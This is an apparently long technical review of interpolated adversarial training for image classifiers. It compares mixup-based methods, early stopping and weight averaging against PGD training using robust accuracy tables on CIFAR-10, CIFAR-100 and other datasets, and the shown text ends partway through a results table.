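But blending raises the training loss by about as much as it reduces the allowed gap between training loss and loss on new images, so for any given network the two effects cancel. Suppose that the training loss without blending is 0.1, and that Theorem 3 allows the loss on new images to be 0.5 higher. If blending adds 0.2 to the training loss, Theorem 2 takes about 0.2 off the allowed gap. The limit on the loss for new images is about 0.6 either way. Blending can lower this limit only by leading training to a different network.

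Theorem 4 offers a reason why clean accuracy might recover. It rewrites the loss on attacked blends as the loss on the attacked images plus two penalties on the steepness of the network's score. One penalty is always positive, and the other can't be negative once the network classifies every attacked training image correctly by a sufficient margin. The steepness is the size of the weight vector in a linear classifier, and it depends on the product of the layers' weights in a deep network without bias terms. Smaller weights reduce common bounds on the Rademacher complexity. Zhang and colleagues had already derived similar penalties for mixup on clean images.

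These penalties don't always keep weights small, because they shrink as the network becomes confident. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with two attacked images, the loss on those images plus both penalties keeps falling as larger weights raise the scores, but the exact loss on the blends eventually rises again, reaching 0.53 at a score of 12. Mixing therefore limits the weights in this example through the remainder that Theorem 4 leaves unspecified.

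### Does adversarial training enlarge the weights?

Lamb and colleagues use linear regression to argue that adversarial training makes weights unnecessarily large. Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 5. Gradient descent from zero adds only multiples of the input to the weights, so it ends at (2, 1), which fits because 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The weights (2.5, 0) also fit, but their Euclidean length is 2.5, compared with about 2.24 for (2, 1). An attack changes the input's direction, so training on attacked inputs can push the weights away from the shortest solution.

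Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out where such training ends. Under attack, the worst error on an example is

|y − x·w| + ε × (size of w)

The size of w is the sum of the weights' absolute values for attacks with a per-pixel limit, and the Euclidean length of w for attacks with a Euclidean limit. Adversarial training thus penalises large weights. If there are more weights than examples and the attack is small enough, adversarial training finds the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. A large enough attack drives all the weights to zero.

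In the example, per-pixel attacks with an epsilon below 2 lead to the weights (2.5, 0). These have a greater Euclidean length than (2, 1), as Lamb and colleagues argue, but their absolute values add up to 2.5 instead of 3. An attack with an epsilon of 1 therefore shifts the prediction by 2.5 instead of 3. Euclidean attacks of the same size would leave the weights at (2, 1).

Longer weight vectors don't always lower clean accuracy either. In an example based on Raghunathan and colleagues' analysis, the correct weights for two features are (4, 0), but the original training data don't vary in those features, so ordinary training leaves both weights at 0. Adding one example in which both features equal 1 changes the shortest solution to (2, 2). If both features have a variance of 1 in new data, the average squared error falls from 16 to 8. If the second feature has a variance of 5 instead, the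 error rises from 16 to 24. The weights grow by the same amount in both cases, so their length alone doesn't determine the effect on accuracy.

Lamb and colleagues also measured the weights of a six-layer fully connected network with 512 hidden units, trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Adversarial training raised the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of all the weights in a layer) in every layer, and the spectral norm (the greatest factor by which a layer can stretch its input) in most layers. IAT avoided or reduced these increases.

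This matches their prediction, but Terzi and colleagues found that adversarial training made weights smaller when the Euclidean limit on the attack was above 1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a per-pixel attack with an epsilon of 8 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so the Fashion-MNIST pattern may not hold on CIFAR-10. The networks in the main experiments also use batch normalisation, which largely cancels any change in the overall scale of the preceding layer's weights. Showing that smaller weights cause the recovery would require shrinking the weights of a PGD-trained network without mixing and checking whether clean accuracy rose.

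### Does IAT only trade robustness for accuracy?

If IAT only shifted the balance towards clean images, PGD training could do the same by giving the clean loss more weight. Lamb and colleagues varied that weight on CIFAR-10. Their equal-weight results match those for PreActResNet18 and IAT with mixup. PGD-7 here uses an epsilon of 8.

| Weight on clean loss | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Clean accuracy, IAT | PGD-7, PGD training | PGD-7, IAT |
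|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.22% | 88.76% | 42.08% | 44.59% |
| 40% | 85.21% | 89.37% | 41.98% | 44.56% |
| 50% | 85.88% | 89.88% | 42.24% | 44.57% |
| 60% | 85.85% | 90.11% | 41.58% | 43.52% |
| 80% | 87.80% | 89.70% | 41.44% | 35.58% |

Raising the clean weight in PGD training from 50% to 80% adds 1.9 points of clean accuracy, about half of what mixing adds at equal weights, and lowers accuracy under PGD-7 by 0.8 points. With a clean weight of 60% or less, IAT beats every PGD-trained network in the table on both measures.

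IAT is more sensitive to the weighting. With 80% of the weight on the clean loss, its accuracy under PGD-7 is nine points lower than with equal weights, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower too. Blending already weakens many of the attacks in training, so the model may learn too little from them when the adversarial loss also has a small weight.

However, PGD-7 is a favourable test for IAT. At equal weights, IAT beats PGD training by 2.3 points under PGD-7 but trails it by 3.8 under AutoAttack. Lamb and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of weights with AutoAttack. PGD training at equal weights loses 4.8 points between the two attacks. If it lost the same amount with a clean weight of 80%, its accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 36.6%, compared with 33.7% for IAT at equal weights. IAT would then be 2.1 points more accurate on clean images but 3.0 points less robust, so compared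 with the reweighted baseline, it could be trading robustness for clean accuracy.

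## Does mixing prevent robust overfitting?

Mixing reduces robust overfitting but doesn't prevent it in IAT. Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in adversarial training, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. It matters when interpreting IAT's results because Lamb and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, long enough for a PGD-trained model to lose much of its robustness.

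### Robust accuracy peaks partway through training

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. They trained WideResNet28-10 on the same schedule as Lamb and colleagues. Accuracy under PGD-10 at an epsilon of 8 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training, then fell to 48.6% by the end.

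The same thing happened on other datasets. In this table, "best" is the highest robust accuracy on test images during training, and "end" is the average over the last five passes. The attack is PGD-10 with an epsilon of 8, or 4 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Robust, best | Robust, end | Clean, at best | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
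| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls, so a researcher tracking only clean accuracy would miss the decline. The ImageNet figures are less certain because accuracy fluctuated a lot from pass to pass.

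A weak training attack doesn't explain robust overfitting, since the network loses robustness even to the attack it trains on. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of the CIFAR-10 network, they raised its best robust accuracy to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy to 51.2%, but that still left a gap of seven points. Reducing the learning rate more gradually made the accuracy curves smoother and lowered their peak, but accuracy still declined afterwards.

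*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at large attack sizes (epsilons) and less pronounced at an epsilon of 2. Researchers have not settled on a cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, and cites studies that link it to memorisation of hard training examples and to sharp loss landscapes, in which a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

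### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to use the network saved at its best point in training. Choosing that point by looking at the test images would be cheating, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the network that did best on them. For PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this network had 53.1% accuracy under PGD-10 on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the network that did best on the test images themselves.

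Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. TRADES, for example, had reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement on PGD training, but its published code stopped training one pass after the first cut in the learning rate. PGD training with the best checkpoint reached 57.7% under the same attack on the same architecture.

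Other remedies change the training problem. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the attack maximises the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the right one's, instead of maximising the loss that training minimises. Robust overfitting disappeared in those experiments. Mixing rests on a simpler idea, that a network should be less able to memorise its training set if it rarely trains on the same image twice.

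### Mixup in Rice and colleagues' tests

Rice and colleagues added mixup to PGD training of PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and varied α from 0.2 to 2.0. The best value was 1.4, which mixes images slightly more evenly than the α of 1 in IAT with mixup.

| Training | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, end | Clean, at best | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
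| PGD training with mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% | 76.7% |

For early stopping, "end" means the network chosen with the 1,000 held-out images. Mixup kept more robustness to the end of training than plain PGD training usually does, but the final mixup network was still about two points less robust than an early-stopped network trained without mixup. Mixup with early stopping did about as well as early stopping alone.

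Overfitting may not explain all of the 2.8-point fall with mixup. Rice and colleagues saw mixup's robust accuracy improve steadily over training but vary from one pass to the next, with a spread of 1.3 points over the last five passes. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, which widens the gap between the best and final accuracy even if the model isn't getting worse.

Mixup lowered clean accuracy here but raises it in IAT, possibly because Rice and colleagues trained only on attacked images, whereas half of IAT's loss comes from blends of clean ones. If so, much of IAT's gain in clean accuracy comes from the clean blends. The larger α could also have contributed to the difference.

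### Weight averaging makes mixup useful

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that mixup does improve robustness when combined with weight averaging. This technique keeps a second copy of the network's weights, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

The current weights train as usual, and the averaged copy classifies test images. With a τ of 0.999, each new set of weights makes up 0.1% of the average, and its influence halves about every 700 steps, or roughly seven passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size in these experiments.

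Averaging helps because networks from different points in training make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one training run that had nearly the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two both got right. Combining the snapshots' predictions can correct some of these errors, and averaging their weights has about the same effect if the network's output changes almost linearly between snapshots.

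Averaging snapshots of the network helps only if they are about equally good. In ordinary adversarial training, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, which makes the averaged network less robust. With mixup, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate falls, so averaging benefits from the differences between snapshots without this loss. This is why the averaged network was more robust with mixup than without it, even though mixup clearly lowered the best robust accuracy of the unaveraged network.

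The best τ depended on whether robust overfitting occurred, which supports this explanation. With only random cropping, robust accuracy was highest at a τ of 0.9925, which halves a snapshot's influence in about one pass through the training data. Longer averages included too many overfitted snapshots. With CutMix, an augmentation that prevented robust overfitting, longer averages were always better.

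### Why pasting beats blending

CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels by area. If a 16-by-16 patch of a ship covers a quarter of a 32-by-32 image of a cat, the label is 75% cat and 25% ship. Unlike in mixup, each pixel comes from one image.

Rebuffi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet28-10, using the TRADES loss, weight averaging and early stopping. They tested the models at an epsilon of 8 by combining AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with another attack that targets wrong classes one by one.

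| Augmentation | Robust accuracy | Change from cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 54.4% | – |
| Mixup | 55.4% | +0.9 |
| CutMix | 57.5% | +3.1 |

The standard AutoAttack gave almost the same result for CutMix, 57.6%. Mixup's gain is small, and it is slightly uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 55.6% instead. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports a spread of 0.4 points across ten networks trained with cropping alone, so CutMix's lead is far too large to be chance, but chance might explain part of mixup's.

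Without weight averaging, CutMix's best result was no better than cropping's. This agrees with *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, which lists mixup and CutMix among the methods that had failed to beat simple flipping and cropping with early stopping.

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on low-level features such as edges and textures. Blending two photographs overlays their edges, while pasting a patch from one onto the other leaves edges intact except along the patch's border. In a separate test of single transformations, inverting an image's colours gave robust accuracy five to seven points below the median transformation, and reducing the number of colour levels gave results up to four points below it. These results fit the suggestion, although neither transformation is much like blending.

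CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of the image. Mixup worked best with an α of 0.2, at which about two-thirds of blends give one image more than 90% of the weight. A larger α made the network underfit, meaning it couldn't fit even its training images well, while a much smaller α let robust overfitting return.

This result contradicts Rice and colleagues, who preferred an α of 1.4. The two groups used different networks and losses, and Rice and colleagues chose α by robust accuracy at the end of training, when there is the most overfitting for stronger mixing to prevent. The result suggests that an α of 1 may be too high for IAT to reach its best robustness.

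In the earlier version, Rebuffi and colleagues also attribute CutMix's lead to the variety of the images it creates. They generated 10,000 images with each method and found each image's nearest neighbour by a measure of visual similarity. For mixup, 96% were closest to a training image and 0.3% to a test image, compared with 84% and 4.5% for CutMix and about 30% each for photographs from outside CIFAR-10. By this measure, blended images are a poor substitute for new photographs, which weakens the idea that IAT works by enlarging the training set.

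CutMix also has limits. On ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. It improved both on the wide network. On SVHN, it raised robust accuracy by only half a point, probably because many SVHN images already contain parts of neighbouring digits.

These results don't transfer directly to IAT, because Rebuffi and colleagues mixed the images first and then attacked the mixtures. They also tried IAT's order, attacking first and then mixing, and found it significantly worse, because changing an image after the attack destroys part of the perturbation. Attacking the mixtures would keep the full perturbation in IAT's training images, but it might lower clean accuracy somewhat.

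### Stopping IAT early

Lamb and colleagues tried early stopping with IAT on CIFAR-10. The figures match those for PreActResNet18 and IAT with mixup.

| IAT with mixup | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 89.88% | 38.38% |
| Early stopping | 89.38% | 41.42% |

Early stopping raised robust accuracy by 3.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point, so mixing had not removed robust overfitting. The drop in robust accuracy from overfitting was smaller than the 6.6 to 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues found for PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and close to the 2.8 points they found with mixup.

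Lamb and colleagues describe early stopping as complementary to IAT, and it is worth using whenever IAT is used. Weight averaging might help more, since IAT's robustness declines slowly enough for averaging to be useful, but their experiments don't include it.

### Best checkpoint or last

Which method looks more robust can depend on when training stops, as in Rice and colleagues' results for PGD training and TRADES on CIFAR-10, with WideResNet28-10 and PGD-10 at an epsilon of 8.

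| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

PGD training leads TRADES by 1.8 points of robust accuracy when each is measured at its best checkpoint, but TRADES leads by 0.8 points at the end of training because it loses less after its peak. Comparing final checkpoints therefore favors methods that resist overfitting, even if early stopping would have made that resistance unnecessary.

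The main IAT results lack a fair baseline because Lamb and colleagues give no early-stopped result for their small PGD-trained network. That network had 39.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at the end of training. IAT scored 2.4 points higher, but with early stopping. If the baseline gained as much from early stopping as Rice and colleagues' networks did, it would reach about 46% and lead IAT by four or five points. The gain could be smaller, because Lamb and colleagues' baseline also trained on clean images.

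The difference between checkpoints may also help explain why other groups found larger losses in robustness. When Chen and colleagues compared the best checkpoints of ResNet-18, IAT's accuracy under PGD-20 was ten points lower than PGD training's. IAT should still be more accurate on clean images with early stopping, which lowered the clean accuracy of Rice and colleagues' wide network by only half a point.

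The CIFAR-100 results have the same problem. For PreActResNet18 at the end of training, Lamb and colleagues report 16.4% accuracy under PGD-20 with PGD training, 18.3% for IAT with mixup and 18.8% for IAT with Manifold Mixup. These figures don't share the anomaly of the wide network's results. But IAT's lead of about two points is much smaller than the 6.7 points that PGD training lost to overfitting in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, so IAT may be ahead only because it overfits less.

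Later studies usually avoid robust overfitting by stopping each network's training when it performs best. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD attacks on a validation set to decide when to stop, then tests the final network with AutoAttack.

### A newer test with AutoAttack

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) retrained IAT in *Generalist++* to compare it with their own method, which trains separate networks for different goals and periodically averages their weights. They also included PGD training on equal parts clean and attacked images, a baseline missing from most outside tests of IAT. Training lasted 120 passes over the data, and the attacks used an epsilon of 8.

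| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| | PGD training, half clean | 87.34% | 44.51% | 40.06% |
| | IAT | 83.70% | 40.83% | 35.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet32-10 | PGD training | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
| | PGD training, half clean | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% |
| | IAT | 88.04% | 48.85% | 42.23% |
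| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 60.10% | 28.22% | 23.87% |
| | PGD training, half clean | 60.87% | 22.64% | 19.17% |
| | IAT | 57.04% | 21.40% | 15.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet32-10 | PGD training | 57.74% | 29.07% | 25.64% |
| | PGD training, half clean | 63.75% | 26.11% | 22.98% |
| | IAT | 63.21% | 23.16% | 18.89% |

The half-clean baseline separates the effect of the clean images from that of mixing. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding clean images lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.3 points, and mixing lowers it by another 4.9. In all four comparisons, IAT is 2.6 to 4.9 points less robust than half-clean PGD training, so the clean images alone can't explain its losses in outside tests.

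IAT also has lower clean accuracy than half-clean PGD training in all four, which contradicts the other groups' results. Its 83.7% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is well below the 86% to 91% that others obtained on similar small networks, so the training settings may not have suited IAT. For ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list a weight decay seven times as large as Rice and colleagues used. Combined with mixup, this much weight decay could easily make a small network underfit.

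IAT did better on the wide CIFAR-10 network. Under AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of about 0.5, that network had 59.7% accuracy with IAT, 55.5% with half-clean PGD training and 54.0% with PGD training on attacked images alone. On ResNet-18, however, IAT was the least robust of the three under this attack too, with 51.4%, so its advantage against Euclidean attacks isn't consistent across networks.

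## How do other combinations compare, and where do robust classifiers stand now?

Several other methods also use blending during adversarial training. Those that blend images improve on PGD training by at most one or two percentage points under AutoAttack, where results are available, and some lose clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers improved much more by using very large networks and tens of millions of generated images. Two of them have about 93% clean accuracy and 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8.

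The methods have confusingly similar names but differ in what they blend and when the attack runs.

| Method | What it blends | When the attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | Different images | Before blending |
| Mix-then-attack training | Different images | After blending |
| Adversarially optimised mixup | Different images | Through the blend, on both images at once |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | An image and an exaggerated attack on it | Before blending |
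| Robust Alignment | Two altered copies of one image | Before blending |
| Interval mixup | Boxes around different images | Never; training uses worst-case bounds |
| Parameter interpolation adversarial training | Network weights | As in PGD training |

Adversarial interpolation training doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the interpolation happens inside the attack.

### Blending an image with its own attack

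*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) blends each image with a point beyond its attacked copy. If PGD changes an image x by δ, this point, called the adversarial vertex, is x + γδ. With γ = 2, the vertex is twice as far from the image as the attacked copy is. The network trains on random points between the image and the vertex, with labels that become less certain towards the vertex.

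On CIFAR-10, the label at the vertex gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. For a pixel that the attack changed by 8, the training targets are as follows.

| Change to the pixel | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For an image changed by 8, this method sets a target confidence of 55%, whereas PGD training would set 100%. Half of its training points lie farther from the original image than the attacked image does. Unlike IAT, it never blends images of different objects, so it provides no training targets in the large gaps between photographs.

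The idea comes from a toy model of overfitting. In the model, the data have one strong feature and ten weak ones, but the training set is so small that two of the weak ones look strong by chance. Adversarial training relies on the three features that look strong and drives the weights of the other eight towards zero. On new data, the score varies least if each of the eight has a weight of 0.08 and each of the three has 0.12, so the eight should have 64% of the total weight. Softer labels are meant to stop training before the eight weights get close to zero.

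Lee and colleagues tested a wide residual network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8. The table includes PGD training with label smoothing, which gives the correct class a target of 0.8 and shares the rest among the other classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.88% | 62.68% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| PGD training with label smoothing | 87.28% | 66.09% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
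| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.24% | 78.25% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

Vertex mixup's lead over PGD training falls from 15.6 points under FGSM to 11.9 under PGD-20 and 6.3 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Label smoothing alone provides about half of the 6.3-point gain. Lee and colleagues noticed this pattern and warned that the method may not withstand attacks unlike the one used in training. Their PGD-trained network also began to overfit halfway through training, while the vertex-mixup network kept improving, so a comparison at the end of training would favour vertex mixup.

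Their highest scores come from combining vertex mixup with feature scattering, which gave 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 82.3% under PGD-20 and 69.5% under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack. These numbers are suspect because Croce and Hein found feature scattering on its own far less robust than reported. The combination is also extremely sensitive to the label settings. Across six settings, clean accuracy stayed between 91.9% and 93.1%, while accuracy under PGD-20 ranged from 53.4% to 82.3%.

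On CIFAR-100, the combined network was slightly more accurate under FGSM (78.9%) than on clean images (78.6%). An attack that makes images easier to classify is following misleading gradients. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the way vertex mixup works, but gradient masking could also produce it. Their main results include no AutoAttack scores, so the method's robustness is uncertain.

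### Attacking through the blend

In IAT, PGD attacks each image separately and the blending then cancels part of what it did. Bunk and colleagues avoided this by letting PGD see the blend. At each step, their adversarially optimised mixup computes

x̃ = λ(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)(xⱼ + δⱼ)

and changes both δᵢ and δⱼ in the direction that takes the network's prediction for x̃ furthest from the blended label. The two changes now push the blend the same way. In the earlier two-pixel example, the attacks partly cancelled and left a change of 0.04 in each pixel of the blend. Here the blend can move by the full 0.1. The attack can also adjust λ, within limits that keep one image dominant.

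Rice and colleagues kept the full perturbation in a simpler way, by blending first and then attacking the result. Bunk and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network trained only on attacked images. They used a version of AutoAttack that needs less computation, which gave 48.7% for their own network, compared with 48.6% from the full version.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack, cheap version |
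|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Adversarially optimised mixup | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Compared with PGD training, adversarially optimised mixup raises accuracy by 4.2 points under PGD-100 but by only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points. With WideResNet-34, it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.1. On CIFAR-100, it raises accuracy under PGD-100 from 24.9% to 29.1% and lowers clean accuracy from 56.7% to 52.0%, but there is no AutoAttack result for that dataset.

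The attack-then-mix row is IAT without the clean images, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower than that of PGD training. This is the most direct evidence that IAT's gain in clean accuracy comes mainly from blending clean images rather than attacked ones. Blending the attacked images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points, much less than IAT loses in most tests. The mixing here (α = 0.5) was weaker than in the original IAT experiments, so stronger mixing might reduce accuracy more.

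Bunk and colleagues attribute their gain to the attack searching a larger region than in mix-then-attack training. The region is larger only when the attack can change λ. If λ is fixed, λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ can take any value from −epsilon to epsilon in each pixel, which is the same box that mix-then-attack training searches. With λ fixed, their method still had 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.1 points more than mix-then-attack training. This 1.1-point gain must come from details of the search or from chance, and they don't report how much results vary between runs.

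### Adversarial interpolation training

Adversarial interpolation training, which Zhang and Xu proposed in 2020, is easy to confuse with IAT. Its training attack changes an image so that its features move towards those of another. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.7% at an epsilon of 8. When Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack, this fell to 36.45%, one of the largest drops among the 49 models they evaluated.

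The results of the separate attacks suggest why the original test was so far off.

| Attack on adversarial interpolation training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.25% |
| Improved PGD with cross-entropy loss | 71.40% |
| Random search without gradients | 66.88% |
| Search for the smallest change, by target class | 38.99% |
| Improved PGD with the DLR loss, by target class | 37.54% |
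| All four together | 36.45% |

Random search found more adversarial examples than PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Targeting specific classes also made a difference. The untargeted DLR attack, which counts any wrong class as a success, left accuracy at 49.4%.

In the same evaluation, adversarial interpolation training is 3.1 points more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network on clean images and 7.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. IAT similarly gains clean accuracy and loses robustness, but its published results never overstated its robustness by anything close to the 32 points for adversarial interpolation training.

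### Averaging weights instead of images

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (PIAT) blends no images at all. After each pass through the training data, it averages the network's new weights θ with the averaged weights θ′ from the previous pass:

θ′ₙ = λθ′ₙ₋₁ + (1 − λ)θₙ, with λ = (n + 1) / (n + 10)

The old weights make up 18% of the average after the first pass and 93% after the 120th. Training then continues from the averaged weights, unlike in ordinary weight averaging. This is meant to stop the decision boundary from jumping around early in training and becoming too complicated later.

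The full method also adds a penalty, called NMSE, when the relative sizes of the network's scores differ between a clean image and its attacked copy. These are the CIFAR-10 results at an epsilon of 8.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, best checkpoint | PGD training | 84.28% | 46.33% |
| | PIAT with NMSE | 80.96% | 48.80% |
| ResNet-18, last checkpoint | PGD training | 85.62% | 41.36% |
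| | PIAT with NMSE | 82.84% | 47.97% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | PGD training | 86.87% | 47.78% |
| | PIAT alone | 85.56% | 48.35% |
| | PIAT with NMSE | 85.04% | 53.83% |

PIAT with NMSE nearly eliminates robust overfitting on ResNet-18, where robust accuracy falls 0.8 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 5.0 for PGD training. On the wide network, weight averaging adds only 0.6 points under AutoAttack, and the NMSE penalty adds another 5.5. Weight averaging helps more on CIFAR-100, where it raises the same network's robust accuracy from 24.0% to 29.5% without the penalty and slightly improves clean accuracy.

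Another misleading name is that of Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, whose method combines loss terms and also blends no images.

### Blending two copies of the same image

Some recent work still uses image blending, in a milder form. *Robust Alignment* starts from an experiment with "boundary samples", the training images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly but an attack can cause it to misclassify with an epsilon of only 0.8. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robust accuracy, and weakening it by a suitable amount raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead sharply reduced robustness.

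The method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed attack size for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each training image, such as different crops, attacks both copies and blends the results. If ẋ and ẍ are the two copies and ẋ′ and ẍ′ their attacked versions, the network should satisfy

f(λẋ′ + (1 − λ)ẍ′) ≈ λf(ẋ) + (1 − λ)f(ẍ)

Like mixup, this method trains the network's predictions to change gradually, but only around a single photograph. Both copies show the same object, so there is no need to choose a label for a blend of a cat and a ship. The network is trained to match its own predictions for the clean copies, and its confidence is allowed to fall as an attack grows, provided the predicted class stays the same.

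Cons-AT, an earlier method, also attacks two copies of each image, but it trains the network to give similar predictions for both copies instead of blending them. The CIFAR-10 results are averages of three runs at an epsilon of 8.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| | Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
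| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| | Cons-AT | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT improves on PGD training in both accuracy and robustness, which IAT has not done under AutoAttack with a per-pixel limit. But on ResNet-18, RAAT leads Cons-AT by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, about the same as the spread between runs. RAAT also changes the attack on boundary samples, so even that lead may not come from blending.

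A stronger version builds on ReBAT, a 2023 method that includes weight averaging. With PreActResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 51.7%. The mean of its two accuracies is 67.2%, compared with 66.9% on the same architecture for a 2021 method that combined weight averaging with distillation (training one network on the outputs of others). When the network and training data stay the same, this mean has improved very little in five years.

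### Blending boxes for certified robustness

All the robust accuracies so far depend on how strong the attack is. Certified training avoids this by computing a guarantee that no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) combines mixup with one such technique, interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and computes the range that every later value in the network can take.

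For a layer with weights W and constants b, a range with midpoint μ and radius r becomes

new midpoint = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The two-pixel cat classifier from the start of this account computes 0.5 × (first pixel) − 0.3 × (second pixel) + 1, and gives the image (100, 150) a score of 6. With an epsilon of 8, the radius of the score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.4, so the score can be anywhere from −0.4 to 12.4 and the classifier can't guarantee "cat". With an epsilon of 7, the range is 0.4 to 11.6. Every allowed image then has a positive score, and "cat" is certain.

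The range is exact for one layer. In a deep network it becomes too wide, because the calculation assumes that all the values can reach their extremes at the same time, which they can't. The excess builds up from layer to layer, so the calculation may fail to certify images that are safe.

Interval mixup blends the midpoints of two boxes, as ordinary mixup does with images, and gives the new box a smaller radius:

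ε′ = |2λ − 1| × ε

The box is full size next to either original image and shrinks to a point halfway between them. In IAT, blending opposing attacks produced the same shrinking factor as a side effect. Krukowski and colleagues shrink the boxes on purpose, because large boxes far from any real image make the bounds loose and the training unstable.

The loss is a weighted average of the worst-case losses for the two labels, rather than a loss on a blended label. For each label, the worst case combines the lowest possible score for that class with the highest possible scores for all the others.

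The experiments are in continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. A second network generates a separate set of weights for each task. The figures are accuracies averaged over all the tasks.

| Dataset | Interval mixup | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | No | 95.62% | 83.82% | 92.94% | 85.64% |
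| | Yes | 98.32% | 83.03% | 97.88% | 82.91% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | No | 64.24% | 45.37% | 59.77% | 60.91% |
| | Yes | 67.45% | 46.48% | 62.39% | 63.08% |
| Split miniImageNet | No | 59.52% | 53.08% | 56.80% | 56.22% |
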